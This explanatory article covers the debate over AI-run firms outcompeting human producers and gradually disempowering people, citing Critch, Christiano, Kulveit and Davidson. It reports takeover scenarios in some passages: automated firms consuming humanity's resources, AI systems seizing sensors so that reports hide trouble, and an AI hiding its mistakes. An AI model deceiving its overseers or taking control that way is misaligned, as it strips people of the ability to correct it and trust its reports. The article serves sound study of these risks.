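# AI systems that outcompete human producers: economic dominance and the risk to human autonomy

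## What it would mean for AI to dominate an industry

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to run small businesses as well as help people run them. Firms that let these systems make most of their decisions may come to produce goods and services more cheaply than human-run firms, and could then take over whole industries by winning customers. Some writers expect this to bring cheap goods and rising incomes, while others expect people to lose control of the economy, and with it some control over their own lives, even if no AI system breaks a law.

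Here, an AI-run firm is one in which AI systems make most operating decisions (what to charge, whom to hire, which suppliers to use), whoever owns it. Such firms have economic dominance in an industry when they supply most of its output and human producers could not replace them at short notice. AI-run firms with 80% of a market would not dominate it if human firms could take back that share within a month. Dominance also doesn't require a monopoly, since ten AI-run firms could compete for the same customers and still collectively dominate the industry.

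### Tools, AI-run firms and assets without an owner

"AI is taking over accounting" could mean that accountants use better software, that an accounting company employs no human accountants, or that accounts are kept by a program no one has authority over, and each of these raises different problems.

An accountant who has a chatbot sort receipts is using a tool. She sets her own fees, picks her own clients, and could go back to sorting by hand if she had to.

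In an AI-run firm, the system makes those choices and people own the business. Such a firm can still employ people. Mint's *AI isn't just another tech revolution* describes a cafe run by the US startup Andon Labs, where an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) supervises stock, hiring and schedules while human baristas make the coffee. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a firm is AI-run. The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company called HurumoAI in which AI agents handled daily operations and held posts such as head of sales, but he stayed on as chief executive alongside an AI co-chief, as Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*. HurumoAI was AI-run if Ratliff mostly approved what the agents proposed, but not if he mostly directed them.

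The strangest case is an AI system that in effect controls assets itself. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), the law professor Frank Fagan gives the example of software that collects articles from the web, emails them to subscribers as a newsletter and takes their payments. If the record of who owns the software disappeared, the newsletter would keep going out and the money would keep coming in. Fagan worries, among other things, that a tax-filing service with no traceable owner might pay no tax on its earnings, undercut the services that do, and gradually replace them. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan discusses, suggests that nobody would own AI agents that other agents created without any human instruction. The law may not be much of an obstacle either. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) recounts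 that the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that anyone could use a limited liability company to give an algorithm legal personality.

Most companies are harder to automate than a newsletter. Fagan notes that owners value managers because nobody can write down in advance what to do when a supplier turns unreliable or a price suddenly falls. An AI-run firm needs a system that can exercise that kind of judgement. But the better the system gets at it, the less reason owners have to check its decisions, and an owner who no longer understands the business well enough to overrule the system has only nominal control. A firm could gradually reach that point without any formal transfer of control.

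How much this matters depends on alignment, AI researchers' term for the degree to which a system does what its owner or user wants. A badly aligned bookkeeping system might hide its mistakes to keep its error count low instead of reporting them. Alignment with an owner doesn't by itself benefit anyone else. A perfectly aligned system would make it hard for customers to move their records elsewhere if its owner wanted that.

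### An invented example: bookkeeping

In an imaginary country, 100,000 small businesses each pay a firm to keep their books. One bookkeeper can handle 40 clients, so the country has 2,500 bookkeepers. A typical firm employs ten of them and has 400 clients. Each bookkeeper costs the firm $60,000 a year, or $1,500 per client. The office, software and insurance cost another $120,000 a year, or $300 per client. The firm charges each client $2,000 a year, which leaves a profit of $200 per client.

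Then an AI-run firm enters. It spends $200 per client on compute, the computing capacity that AI systems run on, and $400 on everything else, including $60 for the few people who handle awkward cases. It charges $1,200, which the human firm cannot match because its wages alone come to more than that.

Fixed costs make it difficult for human firms to shrink and live on the clients who stay out of loyalty or caution. Suppose the typical firm loses half its clients and lays off half its bookkeepers. The office, software and insurance still cost $120,000, which now comes to $600 per client and brings the total cost per client to $2,100. The remaining clients still pay $2,000, so the firm loses money on each of them. It can raise its price and drive more of them away, find a cheaper office, or close.

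| Year | Clients using AI-run firms | Working bookkeepers | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2,500 | |
| 2 | 10% | 2,250 | The most price-conscious clients have switched |
| 4 | 50% | 1,250 | The typical human firm loses money |
| 6 | 85% | 375 | Colleges close their bookkeeping courses; software makers stop serving human firms |
| 8 | 97% | 75 | Almost no client has a human alternative |

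In year 4 the AI-run firms have half the market but do not dominate it, since the laid-off bookkeepers could come back. By year 8 the firms do dominate it. If they all stopped work, the country would be 2,425 bookkeepers short. If each working bookkeeper could train three newcomers a year, the country would have 300 bookkeepers after one year, 1,200 after two, and enough only during the third. Tax returns would be due long before then. Former bookkeepers could shorten the wait, but they would help less the longer they had been doing something else.

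Real bookkeeping is nowhere near year 8. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 1,532,400 US jobs in 2025, at a median wage of $50,670, and projects that the number of jobs will fall by only 6% by 2035.

In one small case, however, clients did lose their supplier overnight. Bench, an online bookkeeping company in Vancouver, shut down without warning in December 2024 and locked customers out of their accounts. It advised them to ask the US tax authority for more time, according to Goodmans' *Bench finds buyer after sudden shutdown*. Within days, the software company Employer.com agreed to buy Bench, and customers could stay or take their data elsewhere, according to GeekWire's *Bench Accounting to be acquired by Employer.com following abrupt shutdown*. Bench had claimed more than 35,000 customers, but Employer.com later put the number of active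 ones at about 12,000.

That rescue depended on what was available elsewhere. In year 8 of the invented country, "elsewhere" would mean another AI-run firm. That would be enough if the trouble lay in one company's finances, but it wouldn't help if the trouble lay in something the AI-run firms shared, such as an underlying AI model.

### Where the money goes

In the old bookkeeping industry, $1,500 of every $2,000 that clients paid went to people for their work. In the new one, $60 of every $1,200 does. For whole countries, economists track the labour share, which is the part of national income that pays for work. The rest is the capital share, which goes to the owners of assets such as buildings, machines, patents and compute. Economic models of AI treat compute as a factor of production, much like labour or land. In the example, spending on compute has replaced most spending on wages, so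 some of the money that used to go to 2,500 households now goes to the owners of data centres and AI-run firms.

The clients also gain, saving $800 each. If they spend that money on things people make, workers in other industries benefit, so a collapse in one industry's labour share does not determine what happens to the country's labour share.

The US labour share was 53.0% of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). On a broader measure, pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income that quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

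The labor share fell substantially long before today's AI, so these numbers should not be read as the effect of AI-run firms. The share was above 64% as late as 2001 and dropped after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, though it has also fallen fast since the start of 2025. The economist M. Ray Perryman gives this history in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History*, and adds that owners do not keep all the income that workers lose. Nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income covers wear on equipment, and about 10 cents goes to taxes. After those adjustments, profits, interest and rents have risen from about 17% of net income in 2000 to 22.6%, which is a real shift towards owners but a much smaller one than the headline figure might suggest.

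### Personal and collective autonomy

Personal autonomy is at stake as well as income. Autonomy is a person's ability to direct their own life, with acceptable alternatives to choose from and without depending on another's goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the core of autonomy as living by one's own reasons and motives. The conditions about alternatives and goodwill come mainly from the philosophers Joseph Raz and Philip Pettit.

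In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz holds that autonomous people are part authors of their lives, which requires having options to choose between. His best-known example, which Wall discusses in *Autonomy and Options*, is a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed him, but the only choices left to him are trivial, so he cannot lead his life on his own terms. The example is relevant to markets because it shows that people can lose autonomy without anybody wronging them. Wall also imagines someone who gets the life they would have chosen but has no control over whether they get it. That person may be content and still lack something, and so might a population that AI-run firms supplied generously with whatever it wanted.

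Raz's test is whether an adequate range of options remains, so the end of bookkeeping as a career would pass if other decent work were open to former bookkeepers. Wall is more concerned about such losses, and argues that the conditions for autonomy are partly conservative, which puts them in tension with the way markets keep destroying old options.

On Pettit's account, a person is free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard example of a slave whose kind master leaves him alone. The slave suffers little interference, but he is not free, because the master could start whipping him tomorrow. Likewise, if a baker's only possible bookkeeper is an AI-run firm, and nothing stops its owner from cutting off her accounts, she depends on the owner's goodwill even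 if the firm charges little and treats her well. Critics reply that Pettit has only found a more obscure way to talk about how *secure* people are from interference. Pettit answers that a slave with an exceptionally kind master might be quite secure but would still have a master.

Power is "arbitrary" when nothing controls it. In one of Pettit's examples, a woman gives a friend the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only at a day's notice, however much she pleads. He has power over her, but on her terms. A baker who could enforce her contract in court, or move her records to another firm, would be in a similar position. So markets need not involve domination, and can even reduce it. Republican philosophers stress poverty as the exception. People who cannot meet their basic needs may submit to an exploitative employer or depend on charity, so people who lose their wages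 can also lose their freedom.

Collective autonomy is a population's ability to set and change the rules by which its economy runs. Philosophers usually apply "autonomy" in the personal sense only to individuals, but the political use is just as familiar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) opens with the people of a region who claim a right to live autonomously as a group. Republican writers use the example of a colony whose distant rulers barely govern it. The colonists may be rich and have plenty of choices, yet they have no say over the laws. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that the American colonies lived in servitude even under light rule, because a power that could take one penny from them could also take their last.

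In the bookkeeping country, people could lose their income, their say in government or their ability to leave a supplier without losing the other two. A laid-off bookkeeper who finds no other job has lost her income, but she can still vote for a government that regulates AI-run firms, and if she opens a shop she can choose between several of them. The baker may earn more than ever and vote in elections that affect policy, yet be unable to leave the only firm that can read her records. A shareholder with large dividends and five suppliers to choose from may live under a parliament that no longer understands the industry well enough to change its rules. One loss could lead to another, but that is a claim about how economies and governments behave, and it needs evidence.

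### Three views of the outcome

In the view known as gradual disempowerment, competition alone could push people out of one role after another until no human, rich or poor, steered the economy. Others expect the few people who own the AI systems to keep control of them. Some economists, using models of wages, expect people to keep paid work and to gain from trade with AI-run firms.

The disagreement is about whether firms without people can outcompete firms with them, and how to interpret the record of the businesses AI has run and the markets it has entered so far. It is also about who would set prices once human producers had gone, whether people could still direct or replace AI-run production, and whether people would keep their political power if nobody needed them as workers.

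## The view that competition alone could take the economy out of human hands

In the hypothetical bookkeeping industry, human firms closed because they could not match a rival's price. AI-run firms would also compete with each other, and some would still have to wait for human approval. A firm whose owner approves every new supplier is slower than one whose owner lets the AI choose. If customers care about speed, the first owner loses business and may stop reviewing suppliers too. In this account, people could lose control of the economy through competition, without anyone wanting to give it up or any AI system trying to seize it.

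### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, turned this idea into a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, several technology companies sell "management assistants", programs that read a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the programs can direct their staff without them, and can even settle quarrels. Companies that don't use the programs fall behind, so they spread through nearly every industry and replace managers, sometimes including the chief executive.

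The automated companies deal fastest with each other. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade among themselves and with new factories whose robots can build almost anything. This group, which Critch calls the production web, can keep running without input from any outside company. One member adapts the assistant to write software, including upgrades to the assistant itself. Within a few years, the last human workers at most of these companies have left with generous retirement packages.

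At this point most people are better off, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace the transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them quiet. It is also hard to make a strong case against the companies in court, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from the low prices.

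People eventually agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then, people depend on the companies' well-defended facilities for their basic needs, and the companies no longer need human goodwill. The companies use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, which machines can do without, until people die out.

Critch tells the story in several ways, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom until the stricter countries give in. In the fastest, self-running trading programs strike deals with almost every major company within 150 days. Critch's point is that the outcome is the same each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one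 person, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. If competition works like this, fixing or shutting down one AI system achieves little, because another firm's system will take over its role. Critch thinks people should work on the competitive pressure as well as the individual systems.

Critch wrote the same ending for each version, so their agreement isn't additional evidence for it. The versions also assume that slow firms quickly lose out to competitors. Real companies can stay inefficient for years, and some customers will refuse to deal with a machine. These frictions would delay the outcome but wouldn't obviously prevent it. It is harder to accept that companies that have made everyone rich would later stop producing for people at all.

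### Where the profits go

Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on training AI systems from human feedback, questioned that step in the discussion under Critch's post. He argued that if each company's AI system is aligned with its shareholders, it will still automate everything, trade at high speed and reinvest as efficiently as it can, because that makes them rich. Competition explains this behavior, in his view, but not why the shareholders would never get to spend the money or why they would spend it on something that kills them.

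Christiano wanted to know which particular decision such a company gets wrong. He asked why the automated chief executive doesn't explain the situation to a worried board and ask what to do, and why no company puts as much effort into securing food and oxygen, when they run short, as into electricity and new factories. Critch had written that the companies' true objectives were opaque networks of parameters, tuned early on for productive business practices. To Christiano, that sounded like saying the companies were misaligned. If so, the story was about engineers failing to make AI systems do what their owners want, and the remedy would be better alignment methods. He also didn't see why the argument wouldn't apply to trade between people, where those who produce more already gain influence and most of what they make still ends up as things somebody wants.

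Christiano thought that firms that care about people would lose far too little ground to firms that care only about growth for it to matter. He estimated that if the average owner reinvests 99% and one owner reinvests only 95%, that owner's share of the economy falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the part of income that people reinvest, the loss is even smaller, because the owner's wealth grows about 6,900-fold and the share falls by 31%. Taxes typically move more than that from savers to spenders, and wars move even more. Keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of such an economy's output, so on this view human values reduce efficiency very little.

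Critch replied by describing how a board might lose control of a company even though its automated chief executive obeys every instruction. At first the system meets the directors regularly, and their comments keep its decisions close to what they want. But the meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the system to check in less often, even if it warns them that its decisions will suit them less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none wants to be the only slow one, and competition law makes it hard for rivals to agree to stop.

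So Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and he thinks it unsafe to round a very high degree up to perfection. His illustration is 0.9999 raised to the power of a million. Suppose each decision that a board hands over preserves 99.99% of what the board cares about:

| Decisions handed over | Share preserved |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 90% |
| 10,000 | about 37% |
| 1,000,000 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴² % |

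The arithmetic is right, but applying it to firms assumes that losses compound and are never corrected. A system that detected the board's displeasure and adjusted would not decay in this way. Critch considered whether nearly aligned systems would correct themselves and doubted that they would do so reliably, but he did not estimate how often corrections fail.

Christiano was willing to call alignment a matter of degree, but he put this chief executive near the bottom of the scale. For him, standard examples of misalignment include a system that keeps the board satisfied from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants, and one that takes your property and won't return it when you ask.

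Critch also suggested that the parts of companies and countries that handle production might cooperate with each other better than the people they work for do. Christiano asked how this would happen between, say, American and Chinese manufacturers, since an American firm that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would lose money, and competition should eliminate that kind of cooperation. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but he and Christiano never settled on a worked example.

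Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its main allies and China accounted for about two-fifths of the world's output and an even larger share of the AI industry. He argued that aligned AI systems would warn these countries' leaders that everyone was about to die, and that a group that small could agree to stop it. Critch was less confident. He guessed that the chance of rival cultures racing each other to extinction in this way was 10% or more this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. He said both estimates had fallen over the previous three years.

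Christiano's argument is stronger than Critch's about the story as Critch told it. At some point after goods become cheap and before farmland is ruined, companies stop giving their owners the proceeds, and lax supervision alone doesn't explain that. A board that skipped its meetings for ten years would have lost little if it still got its money when it asked. But Critch did give a plausible reason why owners might knowingly trade control for speed, and why one careful owner could not change this alone. How far they would go depends on how much work it takes to check on a system. Most boards could manage a review that took a few people two days, but few could manage one that took as much work as training the system did.

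Critch and Christiano agreed on more than their exchange suggests. A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which assumes that alignment turns out harder than he expects. In the story, AI systems design factories that nobody understands, so people judge them by results such as dividends, sales, and camera footage that shows no trouble. Whenever a system cheats, engineers add sensors and penalties. Eventually machines build the sensors too, and systems trained to prevent any report of trouble seize the sensors and make them show that all is well. Christiano blames the training, which taught the systems to make things look good, but people keep relying on these systems because any country that stopped would fall behind militarily. He and Critch still disagreed about what researchers should work on. Critch expected companies to put great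 effort into alignment anyway, while Christiano doubted that commercial pressure would make systems safe enough, since customers will be reasonably happy with systems that only appear to do a good job.

### An economy that no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the view its name and a broader argument, which depends much less on what happens in boardrooms. They make six claims:

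1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
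4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other. Money can buy favourable rules, for instance, and the rules can then bring in more money.
6. If enough of them drift together, people would lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually perhaps even to feed themselves.

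The second claim is the most original. The baker in the bookkeeping country uses explicit influence when she moves her accounts to another firm or votes for a party that promises to regulate bookkeeping. Implicit influence needs no such decision. A firm that depends on bookkeepers has to pay them enough to live on, and their spending steers other firms towards things that people want. The firm also has to accept that a bookkeeper may refuse to hide a fraud. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

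This argument partly answers Christiano, who asked why a firm would stop serving its shareholders, because it doesn't require any firm to do so. People who own no shares have influenced the economy mainly as workers and as customers who spend their wages, and they could lose both roles even if every firm kept serving its owners. Shareholders would still be in control, so the argument doesn't yet show that humanity as a whole would lose control of the economy.

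An economy also serves people who don't work. Pensioners do no paid work, yet firms compete for their business. But pensioners have savings, and they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. Whether a whole population could live without working depends partly on how states treat people they don't need.

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that would push firms to adopt AI anyway. The first is competition, as in Critch's story. If AI systems make better and faster decisions about investment or supply chains, a company that insists on close human oversight is at a disadvantage. The second is scalability. Training a skilled human bookkeeper takes years, but a firm with one good AI bookkeeper can run 1,000 copies as soon as it can pay for the compute.

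Governance gaps are the third pressure. An employer pays taxes on a bookkeeper's wages and must follow rules on minimum pay and working conditions, but few comparable rules apply to an AI system. A person could therefore lose a job to a system that is no better at it and no cheaper before tax. Governments can change this pressure most easily because their own rules create it.

The last is anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop investing in human skills because they expect those skills to lose value. In the bookkeeping country, colleges closed their courses in year 6, when 375 people still worked in the trade. Students won't train for a job they expect to disappear, and firms that expect to automate won't pay for training. The resulting shortage of bookkeepers gives firms another reason to automate. So a forecast could help cause the loss it predicts, even if AI systems turned out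 worse than expected.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, and may even get much richer, but lose their share of influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs, although the economy as a whole is rich.

A population can grow richer while losing almost all of its share of the economy, as a variation on Christiano's savings example shows. The owners still reinvest 99% of their income, but the population alongside them reinvests 25%, roughly the world's saving rate. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that population is about ten times richer but holds about a thousandth of its former share, without anyone having taken anything from it. Christiano could reply that people who cared about their share would save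 more, and that saving gets easier as they grow richer because a comfortable life takes up less of their income. Keeping influence may therefore require little sacrifice, as he says, but people would have to choose to save more.

Relative disempowerment becomes absolute only if something people need becomes scarce. Robots can make more of most things, but they can't make much more land. If data centre operators can pay 1,000 times as much for a field as farmers can, people with ten times their old income might still find bread harder to afford. Christiano did not think it plausible that keeping the planet habitable would become expensive relative to total output. Food for everyone costs around 1% of what the world produces today, so bare survival looks cheap. But maintaining current living standards takes most of today's output, and that amount would become a small fraction of the total only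 after a lot of growth. The riskiest time might therefore come early, when AI-run firms can already outbid people but the economy isn't yet rich enough to support people easily. Even once it is, someone would have to be willing to pay for that support.

### Attempts to fill the gap

The 2025 paper did not settle Christiano's question about the profits, and several later writers have tried to answer it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorses the argument and adds a premise he thinks it needs, that owners will not keep real control of their AI systems. He argues that the best way to reach a goal will be to give it to an AI system and let the system act on its own, and that anyone who refuses will lose to someone who doesn't. This loss of control does not require the systems to disobey, revolt or work together against people.

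The economist Tyler Cowen had objected that AI systems in China and America are unlikely to collude, and that competing powers keep each other in check. He pointed out that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but that societies hardly ever unite to exploit one person. Mowshowitz replies that the argument never assumed collusion, and that checks and balances between humans do not protect monkeys. This answers the point about collusion, but the argument depends mainly on the added premise, which he mostly asserts. An owner can let a system operate freely to make money and still require it to hand the money over.

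Defenders of the paper describe a contest between two teams of people and AI systems. One team tells its system to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other gives the same order but adds that its people must stay in charge. The defenders expect the first team to win, with its people no longer in control. Critics answer that the second team's system can copy the first system's strategy, set aside a small share of resources to keep its people alive, and let them decide how to use the gains.

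Much depends on whether teams that keep human control lose ground once or continually. A team that gives up 10% of its position at the start to make sure its system is trustworthy keeps the other 90%, while a team that loses 1% of its remaining position every year has 37% left after a century. Neither side has measured the loss. Defenders of the view expect it to continue, because checking a system properly will always take time that a reckless rival can save. Critics expect it to happen once, because a trustworthy system can help build trustworthy successors.

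*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which few human shareholders are left, so there is no need to explain why firms would betray them. People befriend household robots, more and more jurisdictions grant robots legal rights, and some ban the ownership of sufficiently intelligent ones. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon become the main producers and consumers, and people become a minority of voters. Farmland then earns more under solar panels than under crops, and most people starve. But this scenario depends on legislatures giving robots property and votes, which competition alone would not force them to do. Fagan's imagined newsletter software, which outlives the record of its owner, suggests that human ownership could also disappear less conspicuously, though running a newsletter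 is far from controlling the food supply.

Two formal models address another gap in the argument, the lack of a worked case in which everyone's sensible choices produce a result nobody wants. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm keeps all the savings, but the workers it replaces have less to spend, and its rivals bear most of the lost sales. Suppose an industry has ten identical firms, and replacing one worker saves a firm $10,000 but costs the industry $40,000 in lost profit, spread evenly. The firm bears $4,000 of that loss and comes out $6,000 ahead. If all ten firms do the same, each saves $10,000 but loses $40,000. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and so keep the worker, which is why the model predicts that the problem will be worst in industries with many small competitors. The model shows how competition can lead firms to harm themselves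 without any misaligned AI. However, it covers only one industry and one period, and people own the firms throughout, so the owners end up poorer but still in charge.

*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes something closer to a loss of control. In its example, two people and an AI agent pass around a single unit of wealth. If one person spends it on the AI agent's services, she gets a benefit of 100 but never sees the wealth again, because the agent keeps buying from itself. If the two people always buy from each other, the wealth keeps coming back, and neither has a reason to change. People who look far enough ahead can therefore avoid the trap, partly because there are only two of them. In a country of millions, a shopper who pays extra for a human baker's bread will see almost none of that money again, so she has much less reason to do it, even if she looks ahead.

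The AI agent in that example keeps whatever it earns, and every version of the argument that ends in complete human disempowerment relies on the same assumption. Competition could plausibly move most of the economy out of human hands if AI systems can hold wealth and spend it on themselves. If people own everything the systems earn, competition could still impoverish many others, but the owners would still hold that wealth. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses "A-corps", which could accumulate resources and might come to control much of the economy. It argues that people could tax and regulate them and would keep the vote, but this assumes that voting would still give people political power.

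Some recent work questions how smoothly this would go. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI systems alone. The bookkeeper would at first lose her clients to another bookkeeper who uses AI and has good reason to defend it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. In one of the accounts it discusses, AI systems come to run society and people never challenge them. But people who lose their livelihoods tend to object, and a strike or a ban in year 4 of the bookkeeping example would have changed the later years.

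*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls such a loss permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or replace whoever is in charge. By this standard, the years when the production web supplies cheap and plentiful goods are not yet permanent disempowerment, even though boards no longer understand their companies. Disempowerment becomes permanent once nobody can stop the companies or replace what they supply, so much depends on how well people can supervise production and take it back.

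Reducing competition might not be enough to keep the economy in human hands. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system with no rivals, told to look after people's welfare, could have reason to leave them with authority in name only, because their power to overrule it might interfere with that goal. Reducing competition would also have a downside. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that people might voluntarily hand over one function after another until they had little control left, but also notes that competition without coercion has been a major force for human progress.

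In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson guesses that such outcomes are ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

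## The view that a few human owners would gain control

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson bases his doubts about gradual disempowerment partly on who receives the money when an AI-run firm sells something. If AI systems can't own anything, the money goes to suppliers, staff, the government and shareholders, and so in the end to people. He accepts that human wages may disappear, but argues that people would still receive income, all of it from capital and most of it going to a small part of humanity.

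### If AI systems earned wages

Davidson thinks competition would keep AI systems poor even if the law let them earn money for themselves. In the bookkeeping country, an AI bookkeeper uses $200 of compute per client. If one charged $500 and kept the difference, somebody could start another copy that charged $400, then another at $300, until the pay had fallen close to $200. The AI bookkeepers would then spend everything they earned on compute, and the money would go to the data centres' owners. If the pay stayed well above $200, governments could tax it at more than 50% and distribute the proceeds.

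A commenter objected that the same reasoning would prevent any company from getting rich, since companies face competition too. Yet some companies earn more than their costs and invest the surplus in lasting advantages. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to cost, though he expected them to come close.

Like Christiano, he sees no competitive reason for owners to give AI systems property. He also asks exactly how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies would lose their power. Like Shulman, he argues that aligned AI systems could warn such a small group in time for it to strike a deal. Its members would also deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who broke the agreement could expect to suffer for it later. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AI delegates competed, and then control whatever the delegates had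 won.

Davidson's guess that such a loss of power is ten times less likely than the main alternatives applies only to futures in which alignment has been solved, and he made it after a couple of days with the paper. He also built the strongest case he could for the other side and found it more convincing than he had expected. In that scenario, hundreds of officials and executives are too divided to act together. AI companies stop selling systems that tell users unwelcome truths, because customers prefer flattery, and many people come to believe that AI deserves to inherit the world.

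His argument includes no protection for people who own no capital. Davidson thinks they could lose their influence without anyone plotting against them, if owners and officials let markets run. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* had similarly argued that replacing labour with AI gives societies less reason to care about people and makes those who already hold power harder to dislodge.

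### Owners in name only

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied in a comment on Davidson's post. He said his argument does not require misaligned AI, at least if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well.

Kulveit mainly argued that money can be collected in a person's name without that person having any say over it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs for the king in about the 13th century. The king could once decide what to collect and how to spend it, but he can no longer do either. Kulveit expects the people formally in charge of states and large companies to lose control in much the same way, because AI systems that work for an institution will serve it rather than them. If a government's systems instead obeyed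 the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and he thinks both the state and the citizens would fight that.

Another commenter pointed out that English kings fought to keep their power. Charles I was executed after trying to rule against Parliament, and James II was deposed after trying again. Later kings gave way peacefully, but they knew what had happened to Charles and James. The example therefore supports Kulveit's view that formal owners could lose their real power, but it is poor evidence that they would lose it without a fight.

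Kulveit also argued that owners may hold the wrong assets. If the economy changes very fast, most new wealth may arise in companies that don't exist yet, and people who own part of today's stock market could miss it. Davidson answered that people could have AI systems invest for them, much as venture capitalists do now. But a defender of the paper noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their adviser was. Davidson agreed that such rules matter, but thought they would favour the people allowed to invest, since the rules restrict AI systems at least as much as ordinary savers.

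They also disagreed about property rights. Kulveit said that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, so an economy without wages would rely more on the state. Davidson asked what would change, given that ownership already depends entirely on the state. Kulveit had a good answer. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve, and without wages everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

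In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit complains that economists writing about very advanced AI assume a few numbers will change while the structure of society stays the same. In a later discussion of the essay, he gave an example that fits his case better than the kings do. A philanthropist endows a foundation run entirely by AI systems, tells it to advance science, and lets it keep and reinvest whatever its discoveries earn. The systems do exactly what he asked, but no person receives the income or influences how the foundation uses it, even if the founder later changes his mind. With enough foundations like this, people could end up owning very little even though no AI system had disobeyed anyone.

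### Hammers and hands

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expect that if human owners keep control, inequality will grow without limit unless governments redistribute on a large scale. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, wealth tends to concentrate until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. They think Piketty was probably wrong about the past but will be right about an economy in which machines can do all the work.

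When rich people save more and buy more hammers, each hammer earns its owner less, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Workers become more valuable because they have plenty of tools. Economists call capital and labour gross complements if this effect is strong enough that accumulating capital reduces the share of income going to its owners, and gross substitutes if the owners' share rises instead.

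Whether capital and labour are complements or substitutes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for machines when relative prices change. They are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) gives the example of wages rising 10% relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2.

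Suppose owners receive 40% of a country's income and the amount of capital per worker doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, the return on each machine falls by three-quarters relative to wages, so the owners' share drops to 25% even though they have twice as many machines. With an elasticity of 2, the return falls by only 29% relative to wages, and the owners' share rises to about 49%. After ten doublings at this higher elasticity, their share would be above 95%.

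Nearly all the evidence so far puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They add that inventors mostly work on saving labour, which makes sense only if labour is the scarce input. But they expect the elasticity to rise above 1 once robots can build, run and repair other robots, because an extra robot will then no longer need an extra worker.

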